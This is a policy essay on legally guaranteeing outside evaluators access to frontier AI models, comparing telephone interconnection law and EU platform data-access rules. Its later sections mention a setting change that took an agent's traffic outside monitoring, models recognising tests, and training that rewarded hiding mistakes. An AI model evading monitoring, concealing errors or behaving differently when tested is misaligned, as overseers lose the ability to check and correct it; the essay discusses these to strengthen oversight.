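Section 252 also requires an incumbent to offer any interconnection, service or network element in an approved agreement to other carriers "upon the same terms and conditions", according to the statute's text on GovInfo. Other carriers can use this right only because the agreements are public, and the statute requires each one to include an itemised schedule of charges.

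Regulators and companies disagreed about how much a newcomer could borrow from existing agreements. The FCC at first let carriers "pick and choose" individual terms from different agreements. The Supreme Court upheld that rule in 1999, but in 2004 the FCC replaced it with one that made carriers adopt a whole agreement or none of it, reasoning that picking and choosing discouraged compromise. An incumbent would hesitate to trade a concession for something else if the next company could take the concession without giving anything in return. If AI evaluators had a similar right, the earlier rule would let an evaluator combine Apollo Research's right to explain the effect of redactions with METR's access to training checkpoints. Under the later rule, it would have to choose one of the two agreements and accept its limits.

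### Agreements, lawsuits and slow orders

New entrants' share of local telephone lines in the United States rose from about 4% at the end of 1999 to about 18% five years later, according to the FCC. German entrants had achieved much less under negotiation without a regulator, but the two markets differed in too many ways to attribute the whole gap to arbitration. Much of the American growth also relied on renting the incumbent's network at regulated prices that a right to negotiate would not have secured.

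Litigation over the rules lasted for years. The FCC issued its main regulations in August 1996, and a federal appeals court suspended the pricing rules two months later. The Supreme Court restored the agency's authority over pricing in January 1999 and upheld its method of calculating prices in 2002. In 2004 another appeals court threw out important parts of the rules specifying which network elements incumbents had to rent out. State commissions kept arbitrating throughout, but companies that relied on rented lines could not be sure how long they would have them.

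Individual agreements also led to lawsuits. An opinion by Judge Berzon of a federal appeals court, for example, concerns the agreements that incumbents had to make with newer carriers. Because the Act lets the parties challenge a state commission's decision in federal court, a dispute can continue past the arbitrator's nine-month deadline.

A signed agreement did not guarantee good service either. In late 1999 competitors in New York complained that the incumbent phone company, now Verizon, was leaving many of their orders unfilled. Regulators investigated, and Verizon paid $3 million to the US Treasury and owed its competitors $10 million, as the Supreme Court recounted in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). The competitors could show what had gone wrong because they had records of each order. An AI evaluator that kept a log of its requests and the developer's answers would have similar evidence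 of delay, but it would have no evidence of material it never knew to ask for.

### A legal right to platform data

Social media researchers face a problem closer to that of AI evaluators. They often want to know whether a company's product harms the public, and the company holds the data they need. Before the EU's Digital Services Act, access to this data depended on platforms' voluntary initiatives, which limited what researchers could study, according to *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) from Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator. Platforms could also withdraw what they had offered. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) mentions that Meta closed its CrowdTangle research tool and that X began charging high fees.

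Article 40 of the Act gives researchers two routes to data. Since 2023, eligible researchers have been able to ask a very large platform or search engine directly for data that is already public on its service. Since October 2025, "vetted" researchers have also been able to seek non-public data through a national regulator. A vetted researcher must belong to a research institution, study systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them, and promise to publish the results free of charge (European Commission, 2025). The researcher must also be independent of commercial interests, keep the data secure and show that the project needs it.

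The regulator in the platform's home country decides whether the researcher qualifies, then sends the platform a reasoned request for the data. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can do so only if it does not have the data, or if sharing the data would create significant vulnerabilities in the service's security or in the protection of confidential information, such as trade secrets (as reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*). In its request, the platform must propose another way to provide access, and the regulator then has 15 days to decide. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) also allows for mediation.

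The European approach to secrecy is sensible because a platform that objects must offer an alternative, and someone else decides whether the objection is valid. Apollo Research's proposal for equal access would put a similar burden on AI developers. But researchers have not yet been able to find out how well the European approach works.

### Few applications and no approvals

Goanta and Iamnitchi's team of three researchers applied for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. They wanted to study paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied through the Dutch regulator, but the Irish regulator made the decision because TikTok has its EU base in Ireland. It rejected the application on 19 February 2026, after about 80 working days, for failing five of seven conditions.

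Some of the failures were basic. The team did not prove that its members worked at universities, because it submitted documents in a language the Irish authority could not accept. It also did not sufficiently justify the data and time periods it requested, or explain how it would publish results while protecting personal data. Two of the team's three members had taken part in a pilot on how Article 40 would work, so less experienced applicants would probably struggle too. The team now advises researchers to treat the application as a legal procedure and to involve their university's lawyers and security officers from the start.

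By 19 May 2026 regulators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). In June the law firm Matheson wrote in *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act* that the Irish regulator had not yet sent any platform a reasoned request. In mid-September, almost 11 months after the portal opened, Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS told a conference that regulators had approved no applications for non-public data (Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*).

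Part of the delay arises because one regulator handles most of the services. The Irish authority was responsible for 15 of the 25 services covered in September 2025, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025). Researchers must also apply separately for each platform, even for a single study. An AI law could avoid both features. A regulator could vet an evaluator once, as it would under the FRONTIER Act's licences, and let the evaluator use that status with every developer.

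Article 40 will soon cover ChatGPT, a frontier developer's product. The European Commission designated it as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, and the stricter duties apply from January 2027, according to National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Irish regulator will share supervision with the Commission. Researchers may then be able to request internal data on, for example, how the service handles election questions. Article 40 is much less suitable for testing an unreleased model, because it concerns the risks of a service already in use.

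### Fighting X over public data

The route for public data has led to more conflict, because the platform decides who gets access. The European Commission found that X accepted only 4.7% of requests, according to *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026). Platforms behaved very differently under the same rule. Bruns cites tracking by the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, based on researchers' own reports, in which X rejected about three quarters of applications and TikTok approved about three quarters. X's acceptance rate looks higher there than in the Commission's figures, perhaps because the researchers who report their results aren't typical of all applicants, but both sources show X refusing most requests.

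In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for data access failures. According to *Digital Services Act*, an article in the German outlet netzpolitik, the decision treats a processing time of more than two months as undue delay. This turned a vague phrase into a usable deadline, more than two years after the duty took effect. The decision also weakened X's confidentiality argument. Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, point out that anyone who paid X $5,000 a month could get equivalent data.

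Researchers have gone to court themselves to get access to data. On 17 February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International access to public data, without quotas, until 30 June, so that it could study risks before the Hungarian elections. The court held that researchers have a right to access that they can enforce in their own country. The same organisation had lost an earlier case over German elections because it waited too long to sue. German courts usually expect applicants for urgent orders to act within a month or two, which leaves little time to negotiate first. AI evaluators have no comparable right under the EU's AI Act.

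X agreed in July 2026 to process applications faster, give eligible researchers free access and drop the terms that forbid them to scrape public data. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) says the board of national regulators considered the plan insufficient, particularly its audit measures. The Commission accepted it anyway after clarifying several points, and gave X six months to carry it out and then submit an independent audit.

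### What researchers find once they have access

Permission to access data is only useful if the data is complete. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, describe a test of the research tools that Meta and TikTok provide. They ran controlled accounts during the 2024 US and 2025 German elections, recorded every post that Instagram and TikTok showed those accounts, and then requested the same posts through the research tools.

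Instagram's minimum follower count alone excluded 49.35% of the posts the accounts had seen. On TikTok, between 17.7% and 23.3% of posts became unavailable within weeks, and the rate was roughly twice as high for political content. TikTok's tool supplied only 32 of the 186 data fields that its website sent with a post. The missing fields included moderation labels and signs that the platform had reduced a post's reach, which researchers would need to study the platform's decisions. Collecting the comments under a handful of viral posts could use up Meta's limit of 1,000 queries a week.

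A platform could therefore approve every applicant promptly and still withhold much of what matters. Bekavac and Palmieri warn that X's audit may miss this if the auditor checks only that application procedures exist. They add that X changed auditors after receiving the only critical report in the first round of the Act's risk audits. The timing doesn't prove why X switched, but its freedom to switch puts the same pressure on auditors that the Gujarat experiment was designed to remove.

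The Commission has begun reviewing the whole Act. The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026) reports that the Commission opened a call for evidence on 4 December 2026 and aims to finish the review by November 2027.

### How far the comparisons apply to AI

Electricity suppliers and telephone companies wanted a standard commercial service. They could tell almost at once whether power was flowing or calls were connecting, and most disputes concerned price and capacity, which a regulator can work out from costs and engineering. AI evaluators look for faults that the developer may prefer to hide, and they may not know what they have missed. A cost formula can't settle whether an evaluator should read a model's training data or publish a paragraph about it. Network regulation is therefore better evidence about how to get reluctant parties to sign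 an agreement than about what an evaluator's agreement should contain.

Platform research is closer to model evaluation because it also looks for faults, but Bekavac and Palmieri could compare the official data with what ordinary users saw. Evaluators of unreleased models can't do this because the public doesn't have access yet. If they suspect a discrepancy, they have to rely on the developer's records or staff, or on a regulator with inspection powers.

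AI models also change much faster than telephone wires. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. If an evaluator had requested access that day under the American telephone timetable, it could not have asked for arbitration until 22 October, after Anthropic had released Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. The arbitrator would then have had until 9 March 2027 to decide. A telephone company could accept that delay because the agreement would serve it for years. A version of these rules for AI would need much shorter deadlines, or would have to cover a developer's future models as well as the current one. Social media has the same difficulty. Stravato Emes (2026) notes in *Why Better Platform Data Won’t Show Regulators What They Need to See* that enforcement cases take one to three years, while findings about a recommendation system can be out of date within months.

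Access to a model can also do more damage than access to a telephone network if it goes wrong. An evaluator with a model's weights could have them stolen, whereas sending a call across a rival's network does not reveal how to build the network. That justifies more vetting than a telephone company faces, but vetting can delay access for everyone, as it has under Article 40. The burden may be easier to manage in AI, since a regulator would need to check a few specialist evaluators rather than every university department with a research proposal.

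The network laws also gave rights to any qualifying company, even if the owner objected, whereas most AI rules and proposals let the developer choose its evaluator. The growth in American telephone competition is therefore weak evidence for an AI audit law that leaves this choice to the developer, even if the law copies the duty to negotiate and the arbitration deadlines.

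## Can fixed minimum terms be combined with negotiation?

American telephone law gave new companies a right to connect to existing networks, let the companies negotiate the details, and provided an arbitrator if they disagreed. A law on AI evaluations could similarly fix some access terms and leave others to negotiation. Researchers and evaluators have already drafted material for the fixed terms, although none of it has legal force.

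### Three levels of access

In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access for outside tests of dangerous capabilities, each including everything in the level below it. "Dual-use" topics have both harmless and dangerous applications.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 adds | Level 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Queries, checkpoints, a helpful-only version, the chain of thought, and the option to switch safety filters off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, token probabilities, control over how the model picks tokens, and the filters' responses | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator defines, and direct access to the filters |
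| Information | Topics excluded from training, dual-use topics included, the system prompt, the model's tools, safeguards and their measured performance, and brief statements about internal tests | Configuration of tools and data connections, settings used when the model runs, and detailed descriptions of internal test methods | A breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, safety training data, and filter thresholds |
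| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Matching words in the Code of Practice | "Best practice" | "The state of the art" | "More innovative" |
| Suitable for | Minor updates and models with low systemic risk | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, releases that depend on the results, or cases where secure tools make white-box access reliable |

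The Code uses the three quoted phrases to explain "appropriate" access, but the researchers matched them to the levels based on their own interpretation. They warn that "best practice" or "state of the art" access may still fall short of the Code, and they expect to correct the levels as practice changes.

Even Level 1's time limit alone would be an improvement, because most documented evaluations have lasted two weeks or less. Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer Level 2 today, because secure interfaces and confidentiality agreements can control most of the added risk. A developer can also mix levels, such as by combining Level 3 information with Level 1 access to the model.

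Named packages could shorten a negotiation, since an evaluator could ask for "Level 2 plus activations" without listing every item. But the lists don't include giving the model raw text to continue, as the most successful tool in the AuditBench experiment did, or editing the model's reasoning, which Apollo Research's experiment on o3 depended on. A contract that promised only a numbered level could therefore leave out some of the best tools for investigating deception. The levels also don't cover computing budgets, staff interviews or publication.

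### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a standard with a checklist, on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Transluce founded and chairs the forum, and Bak-Coleman counts twelve member organisations.

AEF-1 covers the evaluator's independence as well as its access. As *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the standard, a credible evaluation needs at least open-ended queries and ideally access to the model's internals. It also needs enough time, enough computing power for exploratory and repeated tests, and an evaluator that controls the scope, the methods and how the results are presented. Charnock and colleagues add that the standard recommends sharing system prompts, information about training, internal test results and known weaknesses where relevant. If the public can fine-tune a model, evaluators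 should be able to as well.

SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that tested GPT-5.5, helped write AEF-1 and has adopted it for every assessment. METR staff also contributed to the text, though that does not commit METR to following it. SecureBio's account shows how an evaluator can apply the standard without power over the developer. SecureBio requests a version of the model without safety training and reports which versions it received. If it considers its access insufficient, it says so in its public report. A developer may redact confidential business information but not unfavourable results, and SecureBio discloses whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions.

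AEF-1 binds only the evaluators that adopt it. Adan and colleagues point out that the standard assumes an evaluator already has enough access to carry out an assessment. Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a developer's competitor but doesn't expressly bar the competitor from controlling them. Evaluators' donors can also hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. To use AEF-1 as a legal minimum, lawmakers would have to close these gaps and require developers to provide "sufficient" access.

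### Assurance levels for audits

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence readers can place in the conclusions. Their four AI Assurance Levels require progressively more access:

- At Level 1, the auditor has limited access, relies heavily on information from the company, and can mainly describe the properties of one system. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) likens this to the outside tests that developers already use.
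- At Level 2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, and considers risks across the whole company.
- At Levels 3 and 4, the auditor takes progressively less on trust and examines all the relevant systems and processes. A Level 4 auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. The Decoder describes this as "treaty-grade" assurance, strong enough to support international agreements.

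Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They consider Levels 3 and 4 technically and organisationally out of reach for now. An auditor might need access to a model's internals, details of its training, records of the company's governance and allocation of computing power, and interviews with staff, depending on the level and the audit's scope.

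A regulator could instead use these levels to set the legal minimum, requiring Level 2 assurance and letting the parties work out what access would achieve it. This rule would go out of date more slowly than a list of tools. But a developer could look for an auditor willing to certify Level 2 on thin evidence. To address this, Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval.

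### Which terms suit a fixed rule?

A term is suited to a fixed minimum if it should be much the same for most evaluations and the developer has a reason to bargain it down. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and companies without uniform rules. When a term is fixed, evaluators don't have to win it again in every negotiation.

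| Term | What a rule could fix | What the parties could negotiate |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | The evaluator writes and publishes its conclusions; redaction only on listed grounds and by a deadline | How much technical detail to include |
| Disclosure of redactions | The evaluator may reveal that they exist and whether they affect its conclusions | Very little |
| Retaliation | No lawsuits, withdrawal of access or dismissal of staff over permitted work and conversations | Extra protection, such as paying legal costs |
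| Time | At least 20 business days, some of them with the final checkpoint | Start date and extensions |
| The evaluator's test data | No storage, analysis or training without permission | Exceptions for security monitoring |
| Depth of access | A duty to provide what the question requires | Which internals, and through what interface |
| Tools and computing | Freedom to use the evaluator's own software | Developer's tools, token budget and query limits |
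| Staff contact | A right to request interviews | Whom to interview, and for how long |

Readers of any evaluation need to know whether the developer influenced the report. Disclosing that redactions weakened a conclusion will rarely reveal a trade secret, so a general right to disclose this does developers little harm.

Protection from retaliation also matters in every evaluation that involves the developer's staff. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes Mikita Balesni, a researcher OpenAI dismissed, saying that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputes that it dismissed anyone for talking to evaluators. Even an unfounded fear could stop employees from answering questions, whether about hacking or deception.

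Charnock and colleagues' access levels give some support to a fixed minimum time. The minimum is 20 days at both Level 1 and Level 2, even though the evaluator gains fine-tuning, token probabilities and more information at Level 2. Most evaluations also need similar protection for test data. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that current methods protect evaluators' private information poorly.

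The depth of access that evaluators need varies much more. Access to a model's hidden layers added little in a fairness audit but a great deal in some tests for lies. Evaluators' need for the developer's internal tools and staff varies too. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recounts that METR, during its exercise at Anthropic, found that changing one setting could relabel an AI agent's traffic and take it outside the monitoring system. METR noted that some of the weaknesses it found would have been very hard to spot without technical knowledge of Anthropic's systems. An evaluator testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon would have little use for that knowledge.

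### Objections to this sorting

A developer that loses control over publication may compensate by offering shallower access. The bargaining model used earlier can show the size of this effect. In that model, the evaluation earns the developer credibility worth B, each unit of depth costs it c, and refusing costs it a penalty P. If compulsory publication rights add a further cost k, the developer's gain becomes B − ca − k + P, and the agreed depth is

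a = (B + P − k)/2c

With B = 4, c = 10, k = 1 and no penalty, the depth falls from 0.2 to 0.15. The loss disappears if the new rights make the report more credible and raise B by 1. If they raise B by less, the evaluator gains a stronger right to publish but evaluates the model in less depth. With a penalty of 6 for refusing, the drop is proportionally smaller, from 0.5 to 0.45. This objection is a good reason to legally require some depth as well, such as access equal to that of employees doing comparable work, even if the parties negotiate the details.

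Evaluations also vary more in length than the sorting implies. A retest of one repaired safeguard may take two days, whereas Charnock, Williams and colleagues want embedded evaluators to work continuously. The rule could require the developer to keep access open for 20 business days and let the evaluator finish sooner. The evaluator would then have no right that it could be pressured into waiving. Continuous assessments would need a different minimum, such as a notice period before the developer could end them.

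Publication raises a similar problem, because some findings are dangerous to release. SecureBio withholds material that could help someone cause biological harm. A rule can still specify who decides on redactions, on what grounds and by when, while letting the amount of detail vary between reports.

The Frontier Model Forum wants outside assessments to be "fit-for-purpose", which is a reasonable argument for negotiating the depth of access and the tools evaluators get. It is a much weaker argument against giving evaluators a right to disclose redactions, because that right is useful whatever the purpose of the assessment.

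The sorting may also protect the wrong terms. Adan and colleagues studied twelve African evaluation projects and found that those that controlled an evaluation's design, but not the models, computing and funding behind it, were never more than partly independent. Kenya's AI Safety Institute, for example, wrote new tasks for an international exercise in 2025, but there is no record of it running the models. These cases mostly concern unequal resources between institutions, so they are only indirect evidence about developers. Still, a ban on retaliation would be hard to enforce against a developer that quietly invites a different evaluator next time.

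### Linking the fixed and negotiated terms

A standard contract could state the fixed terms in full and leave blanks for the parties to fill in the model, materials, staff and computing budget. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest templates so that the parties don't have to draft each agreement from scratch. They also want a procedure for requesting more access once the work has started, because nobody can foresee every useful question.

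Under a duty to explain departures, a developer would have to give reasons for refusing anything on the standard list or anything the evaluator had requested. Charnock, Williams and colleagues propose that developers grant relevant requests by default and give the evaluator specific reasons for any refusal. Under a stronger version, the reasons would also go to a regulator, which could compare them across developers.

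Evaluators could be given a right to adopt any agreement the developer had already signed with another evaluator, provided they met the same security conditions. They would have to take the whole agreement, as American telephone carriers have had to do since 2004. The legal minimum would still apply, so an evaluator that adopted an agreement for its generous access terms would not have to accept a publication clause weaker than the minimum. Developers would have to publish their agreements or file them in a register open to evaluators.

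Deadlines backed by arbitration would stop a developer from winning by delay. For AI, the deadlines would have to be weeks, rather than the nine months used in telephone law. The arbitrator could be limited to choosing one side's final offer, which would discourage both sides from making extreme demands.

Scheduled review would keep the fixed numbers current. Brundage and colleagues want each audit finding to carry conditions and to lapse when those conditions no longer hold. Lawmakers could similarly give the 20-day minimum an expiry date, so that the regulator would have to renew or replace it.

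### One evaluation for deceptive behaviour

Suppose a law contains all these devices, and a developer plans to release a much more capable model on Monday 14 June 2027. An evaluator wants to test whether the model deceives people when it has something to gain and expects not to be caught. The timetable counts public holidays as business days.

| Date in 2027 | Step |
|---|---|
| 5 April | The evaluator requests Level 2 access, plus activations, a random sample of training environments, and interviews with three researchers |
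| 19 April | Negotiation ends after 10 business days; the developer has refused the activations and the random sample |
| 26 April | The arbitrator decides the open issues |
| 3 May | Testing starts on an early checkpoint, after a week of security checks |
| 17 May | The final checkpoint arrives |
| 28 May | The guaranteed 20 business days end |
| 4 June | The developer receives the draft report |
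| 11 June | Last day for corrections and redactions |
| 14 June | The developer releases the model and the evaluator publishes |

The evaluator hopes to get different evidence from each kind of access. Checkpoints, which Level 2 already includes, may reveal a deceptive tendency that appeared during training but was no longer visible later. Training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards, may show whether training rewarded concealment. Activations may reveal that the model internally represents its situation as a possible test, even when its written reasoning does not mention one.

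If the evaluator had sent its request only when the final checkpoint arrived, the same steps would have ended on 26 July. A developer that wants to release in June therefore has a reason to start talks in April.

The model contract could fail at the start, because the evaluator has to fill in the schedules before it knows the developer's systems. If the evaluator leaves out the records of the developer's own deception tests, it can ask for them later. But if it asks on 24 May and the developer takes the full five business days allowed to answer, the testing period will be over before the records arrive. Requests during testing would need a much shorter deadline, or the 20-day testing period would have to pause while the evaluator waited.

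The duty to explain works less well for the activations. The developer cites the risk of theft and offers ten times as many queries instead. This reason is specific, but it does not show that the extra queries would work as well. In the lie-detection experiments, more transcripts made up for a missing hidden layer on one language model but not on another. The developer could compare the two kinds of access on a version of the model trained to deceive in a known way. Somebody independent would have to check that comparison, because the evaluator could not do so without the access it had been refused.

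If the developer had let a different organisation study the activations on its premises the previous autumn, the evaluator might instead get them by adopting that agreement, along with its rules on devices and escorts. But a developer that foresaw this would be slower to make the first concession. If five evaluators could claim the same terms, the burden on the developer could be five times as large. The developer might also argue that an agreement about last year's model does not extend to this one.

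Only access to the training environments is left for the arbitrator to decide. The evaluator's final offer is to read 50 randomly chosen environments on the developer's premises. The developer offers ten of its own choosing. The arbitrator would probably prefer the random sample, since the developer could leave the worst cases out of a hand-picked one. Charnock, Williams and colleagues note that such data is sensitive mainly in bulk, which also favours a sample. The greater danger is that an evaluator hoping for another invitation may drop the dispute before it reaches the arbitrator. Sending every open issue to arbitration automatically on 19 April would spare the evaluator from filing a complaint. The system would still need arbitrators who understood the technology and had no ties to either side, and few such people exist.

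Even with all the access it asked for, the evaluator might not reach a conclusion by 28 May. Apollo Research declined to assess Claude Opus 4.6 formally because the model so often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. The fixed terms would let the evaluator report publicly that it could not reach a conclusion, but they would not settle whether the developer could release the model anyway.

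Suppose instead that the evaluator finds a training environment that rewarded the model for hiding its mistakes, and the developer redacts the description as a trade secret. The evaluator may publish its conclusion and disclose that the redaction removed the main evidence, but readers have to take the conclusion on trust. If the arbitrator can review the redaction only after 14 June, the public will see the evidence only after the model is in use, if at all.

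Scheduled review could still fail, though more slowly. The Code's "best practice" depends on what developers accept as good practice. If most developers refuse to share activations, a regulator that surveys current practice in 2028 may conclude that the standard does not include sharing them, and past refusals would then justify future ones. The regulator would do better to examine the refusals, along with any problems that evaluators missed and that were discovered after release.
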